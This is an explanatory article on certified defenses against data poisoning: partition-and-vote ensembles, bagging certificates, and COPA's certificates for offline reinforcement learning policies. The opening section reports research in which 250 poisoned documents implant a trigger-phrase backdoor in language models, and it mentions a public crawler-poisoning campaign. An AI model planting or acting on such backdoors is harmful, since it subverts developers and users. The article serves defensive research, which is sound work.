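# Partition-and-vote certificates for reinforcement learning, federated learning, recommender systems and retrieval-augmented generation

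## How splitting data and voting yields a guarantee

Partition-and-vote defenses protect machine-learning systems against data poisoning, an attack in which someone tampers with the data a system learns from or draws on. The defender splits the data into parts, builds one model on each part and combines the models' outputs by a vote. If each item lies in only one part, a corrupted item can change only one vote, so the defender can use the vote counts to calculate how many corrupted items are guaranteed not to change the winning output. Researchers first proved this for classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. They have since extended the method to policies learned from logged decisions, models trained across many devices, recommender systems and language models.

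Poisoning is a practical worry because many models learn from text and images that strangers can supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, though 100 were too few. A hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger is called a backdoor. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data, which is a good reason for defenders to want a limit stated as a number of items. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of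 AI Systems*, described an open campaign to poison training data by giving website owners links to faulty code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its effect is not yet known.

### Tested defenses and proved ones

Most defenses against poisoning are justified by experiments. Their designers filter out suspicious training examples, or repair the model afterwards, and report that known attacks then fail, but attackers adapt. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that better attacks got past defenses that clean the data before training. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defenses and found that the designers of only about 58% had considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and works around it. When the reviewers re-ran a selection on harder datasets and against stealthier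 attacks, performance fell well below the published claims.

A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that no attack up to a stated size can change the output. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover larger attacks, and it does not show that the output is correct.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

The standard construction comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020). It uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a whole number. The remainder when that number is divided by k, the number of parts, determines which part the example joins. For images, Levine and Feizi summed the pixel values. Almost any rule works if its result depends only on the example. If the defender instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, an attacker who inserted one example at the front would move every later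 example into a different part and disturb the whole ensemble.

Next, the defender trains one base model on each part. Training must be deterministic, so that the same part always yields the same model. Neural network training is not deterministic by default because it uses random starting values and a random order of examples, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random seed. At test time, each base model votes for one label, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to the label that comes earlier in a fixed order.

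The proof compares the training set with any other set that an attacker could make from it by inserting or deleting r examples in total. Each insertion or deletion alters one part, so at most r parts differ between the two sets. The remaining parts have the same contents, hence the same models and the same votes. Let label A win with $n_A$ votes and let a rival B have $n_B$. The most damaging thing a corrupted part can do is to move a vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. After r such moves A still has at least $n_A - r$ votes and B has at most $n_B + r$. Write $t_B = 1$ if the fixed order favors B in a tie, and $t_B = 0$ if it favors A. Then A is certain to win as long as

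$$n_A - r \ge n_B + r + t_B.$$

Solving for r, and taking the most dangerous rival, gives the certified size, the largest number of corrupted items for which the certificate holds:

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{B \ne A}(n_B + t_B)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

In words, it is half the vote margin after the correction for ties, rounded down.

If 30 of 50 base models vote for A, 14 for B and 6 for other labels, the margin is 16. When the tie-breaking order favors A, the certified size is 8. Eight corrupted parts could bring the count to 22 against 22, which A still wins, but a ninth could make it 21 against 23. When the order favors B, B wins the tie at 22, so the corrected margin is 15 and the certified size is half of that, rounded down to 7. Changing one of the six votes for other labels to B helps the attacker less than changing a vote for A, since it narrows the gap by one instead of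 two.

The guarantee also holds when the certificate is computed on data that may already be poisoned, which matters because a defender rarely has a training set known to be clean. If the certified size on that data is 8 and an attacker has made at most 8 insertions or deletions, the clean data would have led to the same label.

In DPA, altering an existing example counts as two corruptions, because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, and the two versions may hash to different parts. A certified size of 8 therefore covers eight insertions but only four alterations. Levine and Feizi's variant, SS-DPA, handles attackers who can change only labels. It ignores the labels when it assigns examples to parts, so an example with a flipped label stays in the same part and counts as one corruption. All base models can also share whatever can be learned from the images without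 their labels, because the images are assumed to be trustworthy.

### Random subsamples and what they leave uncertain

DPA uses disjoint parts. Jia, Cao and Gong proved a similar guarantee for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Bagging is an older technique that trains each base model on its own subsample, and the subsamples may overlap. Each subsample holds s examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n available. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model trained on such a subsample outputs A, and $p_B$ the probability that it outputs the runner-up.

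If an attacker modifies r examples, a random subsample misses all of them with probability $(1 - r/n)^s$. Only the other subsamples can produce a different model. At worst, then, $p_A$ falls by $1 - (1 - r/n)^s$ and $p_B$ rises by the same amount, so A remains the winner while

$$p_A - p_B > 2\left[1 - (1 - r/n)^s\right].$$

This argument is the same as DPA's, but with probabilities in place of vote counts. The full theorem of Jia and colleagues also covers insertions and deletions, which change the size of the dataset, and it counts a modified example as one corruption, whereas DPA counts it as two. They also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that no larger certified size is possible without assumptions about how the base models learn.

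Computing $p_A$ exactly is infeasible because it would require training a model on each of the $n^s$ possible subsamples. Jia and colleagues instead trained 1,000 models and counted their votes, but an estimate from a sample can be too high. If 900 of the 1,000 models vote for A, the true probability might be 0.88, and a certificate computed from 0.90 would then overstate the guarantee. They therefore used the Clopper-Pearson method, which derives conservative bounds from the binomial distribution. Its lower bound for $p_A$ is the value at which a vote count at least as high as the observed one would occur only with a small chosen probability. The method gives an upper bound for each rival label in the same way. The classifier abstains if the lower bound for the leading label does not exceed the upper bound for the runner-up.

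Conservative bounds on the vote probabilities reduce the certified size. Jia and colleagues allowed a probability of 0.001 that any certificate in the whole test set is wrong, and divided it among 10,000 test images and ten labels. At that setting, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models establishes only that $p_A$ is at least about 0.982. With 60,000 training examples and subsamples of 30, the certified size then cannot exceed roughly 1,300 modified examples, however good the base models are. More base models would tighten the bounds but require more training.

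DPA gives deterministic certificates, which hold with certainty, and bagging gives probabilistic ones, which can be wrong with a small probability that the defender chooses. Levine and Feizi worked through a case in which DPA's disjoint parts cause only a slight loss in certified size. With 60,000 training examples, 50 labels per base model and 200 flipped labels, bagging's random selection exposes 15.4% of the base models to a flipped label, and disjoint parts expose at most 16.7%. Disjoint parts also need no allowance for sampling error. However, bagging works with learning algorithms that are themselves random, and it lets the defender add base models without shrinking the data that each one sees.

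### Certified accuracy and the cost of more parts

Both papers report a classifier's certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and whose certified size is at least a given number r. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues reached 91.1% at r = 100 with subsamples of 100 images. Accuracy on the test set would therefore stay at or above 91.1% no matter how an attacker used the 100 corruptions, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong.

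The measure is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can choose the best attack for each test input separately, whereas a real attacker must use one poisoned dataset for all of them. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead computed how many predictions a single attack can change at once, formulating this as an integer optimization problem.

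The strength of the guarantee depends on how many parts the defender splits the data into. With k parts, the certified size can never exceed k/2, since an attacker who corrupts more than half of the parts controls the vote. Using more parts raises this limit, but each base model then learns from fewer examples, makes more mistakes, and agrees less often with the others, which reduces the vote margin. Levine and Feizi's results show both effects. In the table, clean accuracy is the accuracy of the vote when nobody attacks, and the median certified size is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%. CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 small color photographs in ten classes.

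| Data and attack | Parts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of one base model | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | none |
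| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 50 | 90.89% | 89.06% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 75.83% | 392 |

On MNIST, 3,000 parts leave about 20 images for each base model. Half of the individual votes are wrong, but the errors scatter over many labels, so the ensemble is right 93% of the time. On the photographs, which are harder to classify, going from 50 parts to 250 raises the ceiling on the certified size from 25 to 125 but lowers the median certified size from 9 to 5. With 1,000 parts, the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images before any attack. The numbers in the label-flip rows are large because of the shared features. A base model that already has a useful description of the images needs few labels, so the defender can split the labels finely while losing little accuracy.

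The same tension appears wherever people have tried the method. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports that, with a fifth of the training samples poisoned, adding parts lowered accuracy but also lowered the rate of errors the attacker wanted. Graph data can make fine splitting nearly useless. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the labels of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven classes. With 281 parts, each base model had about four labels to learn from, fewer than the number of classes. With 80 parts, clean accuracy had already fallen to about 40%, against roughly 79% for a single model trained on all the labels. The paper's remedy is to generate extra labels for each part from that part's own labels and the trusted remainder of the graph, which leaves the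 proof intact.

There may be a limit to how much better splitting can help. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n, and no more. Splitting the data into N/n parts of n examples each already gives a guarantee of that order. If the conjecture is right, the most promising way to a stronger defense is a base learner that needs less data. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* instead changes how the data is split, cutting it into small disjoint pieces and reusing each piece in several larger, overlapping training sets. Each base model sees more data, but one corrupted example now reaches several models, and the vote count has to allow for that.

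Recent work suggests that partitioning may not need so many parts. The vote-margin formula assumes that a single corruption can change a base model's vote, which is often far from true of a model trained on thousands of examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips it takes to change each base model's vote to each label, then searches for the smallest set of flips that changes the overall vote. On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and only 173 with 1,000. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, an idealization, and it covers only label flips. The result weakens the case for heavy splitting, but the method does not replace splitting as a defense against inserted data.

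### What a new setting has to specify

The proof doesn't require the data to be images, or even independent examples. Gosch and colleagues restated the theorem for any collection of objects that an attacker might poison. A designer has to supply a rule that assigns each object to a part independently of the other objects, a measure of attack size, and the number of parts that one unit of attack can alter. The output stays the same as long as the attack size multiplied by that number does not exceed half the corrected vote margin.

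Outside classification, the designer must make three choices that the theorem does not specify. One is the corruption unit, the item used to count how much an attacker controls. In COPA, which covers policies learned from logged data, the unit is a whole trajectory, or recorded run of decisions. It is a participating device in FLCert (for jointly trained models), a fake user in PORE (for recommender systems) and a retrieved passage in RobustRAG (for language models that consult documents). A larger unit makes each certificate cover more tampering but leaves fewer units to divide among the parts.

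The designer must also decide which output to combine. Labels are easy to count, but two correct free-text answers seldom match word for word, so a plain vote over whole answers would be split among many different answers even without an attack.

For a classifier, the natural guarantee is that the label does not change. For a system that acts over many steps or returns a list, guaranteeing an identical output may be stricter than necessary, and a lower bound on quality can be more useful. For example, a policy that takes one different action may still collect nearly the same reward.

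## Offline reinforcement learning: certifying each action

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions. At each step the program observes a state, such as the current screen of a video game, and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the action helps determine the next state. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the goal of training is a policy that collects a high total reward. Programs usually learn by trial and error, which is slow with a real robot and dangerous with a real car. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead learns from a fixed log of past decisions by people or other programs.

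The log consists of trajectories, each of which records the state, action, reward and next state at every step of one run, such as a game or a drive. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that trainers often take such logs from outside sources without knowing how the people or programs behind them behaved. An attacker could edit a finished log or interfere during a run. Interference at one step can alter everything that follows in that run, which is a good reason to count corrupted trajectories rather than corrupted steps.

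A policy is harder to certify than a classifier because its actions affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's test images don't depend on the labels it gave earlier ones. If poisoning makes a driving policy brake at step 40 instead of changing lanes, the policy faces a different traffic situation at step 41, and a certificate computed for the original step 41 does not cover it. The consequences of a changed action also vary, from no effect at all to a crash.

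Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, gave the first computable certificates for general offline reinforcement learning under poisoning. They proposed two guarantees, a lower bound on the total reward of a whole run and per-state action stability, which concerns a single decision. A policy is stable in a given state up to size r if training on any log that differs from the actual one by at most r trajectories would lead to the same action in that state.

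Such a certificate applies only if the program reaches the state in question, but certificates for successive steps can be chained. If every step of a run has a certified size of at least r, an attack of size r leaves the first action unchanged. The second state is then unchanged too, provided the environment responds in the same way, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. This argument certifies the run only up to the smallest certified size of any step, and much of COPA's design is meant to raise the certified size of the steps where it is low.

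### Splitting by trajectory

COPA's training procedure is Deep Partition Aggregation with trajectories in place of images. Wu and colleagues call the base models subpolicies. To assign video game trajectories to parts, they hashed each one by adding up the pixel values in all its frames. In their driving simulator, a state is a list of decimal numbers giving the vehicles' positions and speeds. They turned each number into an integer by adding the upper and lower halves of its 32-bit representation, then summed the results.

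The guarantee requires keeping each trajectory whole. If the defender spread a trajectory's steps over the parts, a single corrupted trajectory of 1,000 steps could affect all 50 subpolicies.

Wu and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned logs, which is the number of trajectories that appear in only one of them. Adding or removing a trajectory counts as 1 and replacing one counts as 2, as with images in Deep Partition Aggregation.

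This count is sometimes stricter than necessary. The hash functions in the experiments use only the states, so an attacker who changes only the rewards or actions in a trajectory leaves it in the same part and affects only one subpolicy. A certified size of 16 would then cover 16 such changes instead of 8, by the same argument that lets the label-flip variant of Deep Partition Aggregation count a flipped label once.

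### PARL: voting in the current state

Per-State Partition Aggregation, or PARL, is the simplest of COPA's three voting rules. Each subpolicy votes for the action it would take in the current state, and the action with the most votes is chosen. Since adding or removing one trajectory can change only one subpolicy, the vote-margin certificate for classifiers also applies here, with actions in place of labels. The certified size at each step is half the tie-corrected vote margin in that state, rounded down.

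Wu and colleagues proved that this certificate is tight by constructing a successful attack that uses one more trajectory than the certified size. In their construction, the learner finds the stored state closest to the current one and repeats the action that received the highest reward there. If the certified size is r, the attacker picks r + 1 parts whose subpolicies vote for the winning action A and adds to each a record in which a rival action B receives a very large reward in the current state. Those subpolicies all switch to B, and A loses the vote. As with bagging, proving a larger certified size would require assumptions about how the subpolicies learn.

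### TPARL: pooling votes over recent states

PARL's certificate is weak in states where the subpolicies disagree. Wu and colleagues call these states bottlenecks, and they argue that an attacker could do great damage by changing the action in a few of them. Their example is the video game Pong, in which one wrong move loses the point if the ball is about to reach the paddle.

Temporal Partition Aggregation (TPARL) adds up the votes that the subpolicies cast over the last W states, including the current one, and takes the action with the highest total. This suits tasks where a good action usually remains good for several steps. If the subpolicies agreed almost unanimously in recent states but are split now, the earlier votes can widen the margin.

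Pooling also increases the damage an attacker can do. One planted trajectory can change a subpolicy's behavior in every state, so a corrupted subpolicy may change its vote at each of the W steps. In the worst case, it switches all W votes from A to B, which shrinks the margin by 2W, compared with two under PARL. If the votes were the same in every state of the window, pooling would multiply both the margin and the possible damage by W, leaving the certified size unchanged. Pooling can raise the certified size if the neighboring states have wider margins than the current one.

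To get an exact certificate, Wu and colleagues calculated how much damage each subpolicy could do. Let subpolicy i cast $x_i$ votes for A and $y_i$ votes for B within the window. If an attacker controls it, A can lose at most those $x_i$ votes. B can gain at most $W - y_i$, since the subpolicy already votes for B at $y_i$ of the steps. Its possible swing is therefore

$$h_i = x_i + (W - y_i).$$

A subpolicy's swing ranges from 0, if it already votes for B at every step, to 2W, if it always votes for A. Let $N_A$ and $N_B$ be the pooled vote totals for A and B. If an attacker takes over a set of subpolicies, A is still certain to beat B as long as the swings of those subpolicies add up to no more than $N_A - N_B - t_B$, where $t_B$ is again 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

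An attacker with r trajectories to plant would target the r subpolicies with the largest swings. The defender therefore adds up the swings from largest to smallest, stopping before the total would exceed the margin. The number of swings added is the certified size against B. Since the swings depend on the rival action, the defender repeats the calculation for every other action and keeps the smallest result. The window is shorter when fewer than W states have occurred.

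Sorting can certify robustness to attacks that a cruder bound would miss. Suppose three subpolicies each choose A at four of the last five steps and B at the other, so A has 12 votes and B has 3, and A wins ties. If the defender assumed the maximum swing of 10 for each subpolicy, the margin of 9 would not cover even one corruption. But each subpolicy already votes for B once, so its true swing is only 8 and the certified size is 1.

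The TPARL certificate is also tight. The attack in the proof inserts one trajectory into each chosen part, with a very large reward for B in every state of the window.

### A state that pooling rescues

Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with six subpolicies and two actions, A and B, where A wins ties. In the current state, three subpolicies choose A and three choose B. PARL picks A on the tie-break, but its certified size is 0 because changing one vote from A to B would make B win.

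In the preceding states, nearly all the subpolicies chose A. With a window of seven states, they vote as follows.

| Subpolicies | Votes for A, each | Votes for B, each | Possible swing, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that choose A in all seven states | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| Two that choose B only in the current state | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| One that chooses B in four of the seven | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A has 36 votes and B has 6, a margin of 30. The two largest swings add up to 28, which is within the margin, but adding the third brings the sum to 42, which exceeds it, so the certified size is 2. Even if an attacker takes over two of the subpolicies that always choose A, A still wins 22 votes to 20.

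The example also shows that a certified action can be wrong. Half of the subpolicies choose B in the current state, two of them for the first time. They may be right, perhaps because an obstacle has just appeared. TPARL would then certify an action that was correct a moment ago but no longer is.

### DPARL: choosing the window by its margin

TPARL uses the same window length in every state, but a length that works well in one state may work badly in another. Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation, or DPARL, chooses a length at each step, up to a fixed maximum. For every permitted window, it divides the vote margin between the two leading actions by the number of states in the window. It then selects the window with the largest average margin and takes the action with the most votes in that window. Without the division, long windows would have an advantage because they contain more votes.

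This flexibility gives an attacker a second way to change the action. The TPARL certificate covers attempts to overturn the vote within the original window, but corrupted subpolicies can also change which window DPARL uses. If a window in which B wins ends up with a larger average margin than the original, DPARL takes action B, even though A still has more votes in the original window.

The six subpolicies also illustrate this. Suppose DPARL may look back over as many as eight states, and all six subpolicies chose A in the eighth. The full window then has 42 votes for A and 6 for B, an average margin of 4.5 per state, larger than that of any shorter window. With the window fixed at eight states, the certified size would be 2. If an attacker makes two of the reliable subpolicies choose B everywhere, A still leads in the eight-state window, by 26 to 22, but the average margin falls to 0.5.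 In the current state alone, B leads by 5 to 1, a margin of 4. DPARL therefore uses the one-state window and chooses B.

This attack fails with one corrupted subpolicy, because the full window keeps an average margin of at least 2.5 and B can lead by at most 2 votes in the current state. The certified size under DPARL is therefore 1.

The DPARL certificate therefore has a second term. For each alternative window and each rival action, the defender calculates how many subpolicies an attacker would need to corrupt before the rival could win in that window with a larger average margin than A has in the original one. A corrupted subpolicy can raise the rival's margin in the alternative window and lower A's margin in the original one, and the defender sorts the subpolicies by the combined effect, as in TPARL. The certified size is the smallest number from any alternative window or from the TPARL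 calculation.

Some steps in this derivation are approximations that favor the attacker. For example, the calculation measures the rival's lead against its closest competitor before the attack, although a different action may be closest afterwards. The certificate is valid but can be smaller than necessary. Wu and colleagues left open whether an efficient exact certificate exists.

### The 2022 experiments

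In 2022, Wu and colleagues tested the three rules on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on Highway, a simulation of driving in traffic. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers trained the subpolicies with DQN, QR-DQN and C51. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the average future reward of each action, while QR-DQN and C51 estimate the whole distribution of possible rewards.

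The main experiments used 50 parts, so no certified size could exceed 25. TPARL pooled votes over four states, and DPARL used a variable window of up to five. Wu and colleagues ran each policy for up to 1,000 steps in the Atari games and 30 in Highway. They computed a certified size at every step and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Environment | Algorithm | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
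| Freeway | DQN | 16.78 | 17.16 | 16.88 |
| Freeway | QR-DQN | 16.79 | 17.31 | 17.03 |
| Freeway | C51 | 16.82 | 17.08 | 17.61 |
| Breakout | DQN | 2.07 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Breakout | QR-DQN | 2.12 | 1.93 | 1.71 |
| Breakout | C51 | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.90 |
| Highway | DQN | 7.16 | 6.27 | 6.32 |
| Highway | QR-DQN | 6.52 | 5.02 | 4.61 |
| Highway | C51 | 7.95 | 6.55 | 6.69 |

The environment affects the certified size far more than the voting rule or the algorithm does. Under PARL, the average certified size in Freeway is near 17, which means the leading action was typically about 34 votes ahead of its closest rival. In Breakout the typical lead was only four or five votes out of 50. These averages only partly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that QR-DQN and C51 often give stronger certificates than DQN. C51 does best in Breakout and Highway, but QR-DQN does worst in Highway under all three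 rules.

Pooling raised the average in Freeway by 0.1 to 0.8 trajectories and lowered it in Breakout and Highway. Wu and colleagues explain this by how often the right action changes. In Freeway, the player moves forward at most steps and stops only to let a car pass, so earlier votes usually favor an action that is still right. In Breakout, the paddle has to reverse direction frequently to meet the ball, and in Highway, the car has to respond to fast-changing traffic. Earlier votes in these two environments often favor an action that is no longer right, so they narrow the current choice's margin or even outvote it.

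They checked this in Highway by counting action changes. With DQN and 50 parts, the PARL policy changed its action at about 56% of the steps and the TPARL policy at 26%. Pooling had made the car slower to react, and it drove much worse as a result. The next table gives the average total reward on clean data for the same algorithm and number of parts, and for a single policy trained on the whole log.

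| Environment | Single policy | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |

PARL lowered the reward slightly in Freeway and not measurably in Highway. In Breakout it scored more than a third lower than the single policy, but the single policy's scores varied so widely between runs that the comparison is rough. TPARL earned a quarter of PARL's reward in Breakout and less than half in Highway. Its average score in Breakout fell as the window grew, from 37.90 with two states to 25.90 with three and 14.95 with four. DPARL lowered the reward less than TPARL did, probably because it could fall back on short windows, and it used between two and three states on average.

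A larger certified size does not mean a better policy, because certified sizes here count any stable action, good or bad, whereas certified accuracy for a classifier counts only correct labels. With 30 parts and DQN, TPARL raised the average certified size in Breakout from 1.08 to 1.28, but the score fell from 58.65 to 13.50. On these results, pooling is worth considering for a task like Freeway, where it improved the certificates slightly without hurting the score, while PARL is the better choice for the other two tasks.

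More parts helped in all three environments. When Wu and colleagues went from 30 parts to 50, the largest certifiable size rose from 15 to 25, and the average certified size rose at least roughly in proportion. Under PARL with DQN, the average went from 9.90 to 16.78 in Freeway and from 4.38 to 7.16 in Highway. In the classification of small photographs, by contrast, finer splitting soon made the base models too inaccurate to agree. The logs held 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout, so each of the 50 subpolicies still had thousands to learn from. The experiments do not show where the benefit would end.

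The guarantees are small relative to logs of that size. The largest certified size at any step was about 0.02% of the trajectories in Freeway and 0.01% in Breakout. With 50 parts it could not have been much larger, because the cap of 25 applies however long the log is. The defense also slows the policy down, because every decision requires the output of all the subpolicies. A run of up to 1,000 steps took DPARL 79 seconds in Freeway and 108 in Breakout, compared with two to three seconds for a single policy.

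### A later comparison

Liu and colleagues ran PARL again in 2025, also with 50 parts, but on much smaller logs of 976 Freeway trajectories and 3,648 Breakout trajectories. In Freeway, the average certified size was 10.1 with DQN and 9.7 with C51. In Breakout, it was 6.6 with DQN and 6.3 with C51. The 2022 figures were about 17 for Freeway and about 2 for Breakout. That wide gap evidently depended on the logs or on how well the subpolicies had learned, as well as on the games themselves.

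Their own method replaces splitting with differential privacy, a property of randomized training that limits how much any one item of data can affect the probability of each possible result. They obtained it by adding noise to every training update, and then had 50 separately trained policies vote. The privacy guarantee limits how far r corrupted trajectories can shift the probability that a trained policy picks a given action. The chosen action is safe if the lowest probability an attack could give it still exceeds the highest probability an attack could give any other action.

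In Freeway with DQN, this method certified an average of 58.7 trajectories, against 10.1 for PARL, at about the same clean reward. In Breakout the advantage was slight, 7.6 against 6.6. With C51 it was larger, 9.3 against 6.3, but the average score fell from 330 to 270. Liu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one corruption, while COPA counts it as two, so for alterations their lead is larger than these figures. However, their certificates are probabilistic, with an error probability set at 0.001, while PARL's are deterministic. Part of the gap in Freeway comes from the choice of 50 parts, which kept PARL from certifying more than 25 trajectories at any step.

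COPA's voting rules require discrete actions, because two subpolicies that output a steering angle as a decimal number would almost never cast the same vote. Its action certificates do not require a deterministic environment, because they take the current state, or the last few states, as given, whether or not chance played a part in producing them. Wu and colleagues assumed determinism only for their bounds on total reward, although Liu and colleagues describe COPA as limited to discrete actions and deterministic environments.

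The two groups also disagree about where policies are most vulnerable. Wu and colleagues expect thin margins at critical moments, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Liu and colleagues expect the largest certified sizes at such moments, because one action is then clearly better than the rest and the policies are likely to agree on it. Average certified sizes cannot show which group is right, because they weight every step equally, whether or not a mistake there would reduce the reward.

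## Offline reinforcement learning: certifying total reward

A chain of certified actions protects a run only up to the certified size of its weakest step. If a larger attack changes that action, the run continues through uncertified states, where it could earn anything from the normal reward to none. Weak steps are common in harder tasks. In Breakout, the average certified size under PARL, which counts votes in the current state only, was about 2, so the weakest step of a typical run could not have exceeded that. Wu and colleagues therefore also certify the reward directly. For attack size r, their cumulative reward bound $\underline{J}_r$ is a lower bound on the total reward of every policy trained on a log within r trajectories of the actual one. The attack may change any number of actions, as long as the total reward stays at or above this bound.

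### Which actions an attack can produce

Computing the bound requires knowing which actions an attack of size r could make the policy take in any given state. Wu and colleagues call these actions the possible action set. When r is 0, the set contains only the action that wins the vote, and it grows with r.

For PARL they derived an exact test. Let $n_a$ be the number of subpolicies that vote for action a, and let $t_b = 1$ if a rival b beats a in a tie, and 0 otherwise. Action a is possible at size r if and only if

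$$\sum_{b \ne a} \max\{\,n_b - (n_a + r) + t_b,\; 0\,\} \le r.$$

With r corrupted subpolicies, action a can get at most $n_a + r$ votes. Any rival still ahead must lose enough votes to tie with a, or to fall one vote below it if the rival wins ties. The sum is the total number of votes the attacker must take from these rivals, and corrupting r subpolicies can remove at most r votes.

Suppose 50 subpolicies cast 20 votes for each of two actions and 10 for a third, which loses ties to both. The sum for the third action is 2(11 − r), which is first at most r when r = 8. The next table gives the attacker's best result at sizes 6 to 8.

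| Corrupted subpolicies | Votes for the third action | Votes left for the two leaders | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 17 and 17 | a leader |
| 7 | 17 | 17 and 16 | a leader, on the tie-break |
| 8 | 18 | 16 and 16 | the third action |

A simpler test would compare the third action with one leader at a time, as the vote-margin certificate does. Six corruptions can raise the third action to 16 votes and lower one leader to 14, so this test would count the third action as a possible winner at size 6. But the other leader would still have 20 votes, so the third action could not win. If the third action means driving into a barrier, the pairwise test would make the reward bound drop sharply two corruptions too early. With only two actions, the two tests give the same result.

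The possible action set also gives information that the certified size omits. In this state the certified size is 0 because one corruption can swap the two leading actions, but only an attack of size 8 or more can make the policy take the third action. The low certified size therefore does not matter if both leading actions are harmless.

### Searching the tree of runs

COPA-Search, the algorithm that computes the bound, starts at attack size 0 with the run that the policy actually produces, whose total reward is $\underline{J}_0$. At every state in that run, it finds the smallest attack size at which another action would become possible, and stores the state, the action, that size and the reward so far in a queue.

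The algorithm then takes the entry with the smallest attack size from the queue, tries the new action, and follows the run from there. In each new state, it computes the set of possible actions at the current attack size and opens a branch for each one. The runs form a tree, and the lowest total reward among its completed branches is the new bound. The algorithm then moves to the next attack size in the queue. A defender who runs out of time can stop and keep the bounds for the sizes already finished.

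For example, suppose a run of three decisions earns 10 points, with certified sizes of 9, 4 and 12. Up to attack size 4 the run cannot change, so the bound is 10. At size 5 a second action becomes possible at the second decision. It leads to a state outside the original run, where the subpolicies are nearly split and two corruptions are enough to change the choice. One action there ends the run with 8 points and the other with 1. The bound must allow for both endings, so it drops from 10 to 1. The certified size of 12 at the original third decision doesn't prevent this, because the changed run never reaches that decision.

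If no step can earn a negative reward, the search can drop any branch whose reward so far equals the lowest total found. The tree can still be enormous. Freeway has three actions, and if all of them were possible at each of 400 steps, there would be about $10^{190}$ runs. When the attack is small, the tree stays manageable because most states allow only one action. In the worst case, the number of states to explore grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Wu and colleagues suspect that a guarantee certain to hold in any environment may require exploring all of them.

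The method assumes that the environment is deterministic and that every run starts from the same state. Without these assumptions, one action could lead to many next states. Wu and colleagues sketch, but do not test, an extension that would repeat each action several times to collect the likely next states and give a probabilistic bound. The defender must also be able to return to a chosen state and try a bad action there. This is possible in game emulators and driving simulators, but not in many of the settings where offline learning is attractive, such as hospitals.

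The bound can be lower than any total reward a real attack could produce, even though the action set is exact for each state under PARL. The search treats every state separately, but an attacker has to commit to one set of corrupted trajectories for the whole run. Suppose five subpolicies vote in three successive states, and each vote splits three to two. The majority is subpolicies 1, 2 and 3 in the first state, 3, 4 and 5 in the second, and 1, 4 and 5 in the third. Corrupting one member of a majority reverses that decision, so each reversal is possible at size 1. No subpolicy belongs to all three majorities, so one corruption cannot reverse all three decisions. COPA-Search still includes the run with three reversals, and that run may set the bound. Certified accuracy for classifiers is pessimistic for the same reason.

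### Why pooled votes make the exact set hard to compute

There is no such convenient test for TPARL, which pools votes over a fixed window of recent states, or DPARL, which chooses the window at each step. For TPARL, Wu and colleagues compare the candidate action with each rival separately. They count the action as possible if, for every rival, the r subpolicies with the largest swings could together overturn that rival's lead. But the attacker can corrupt only one group of r subpolicies, and the most useful ones against one rival may be useless against another. The resulting set can therefore include actions that no attack can produce, but the reward bound remains valid because the set includes every action that an attack can produce.

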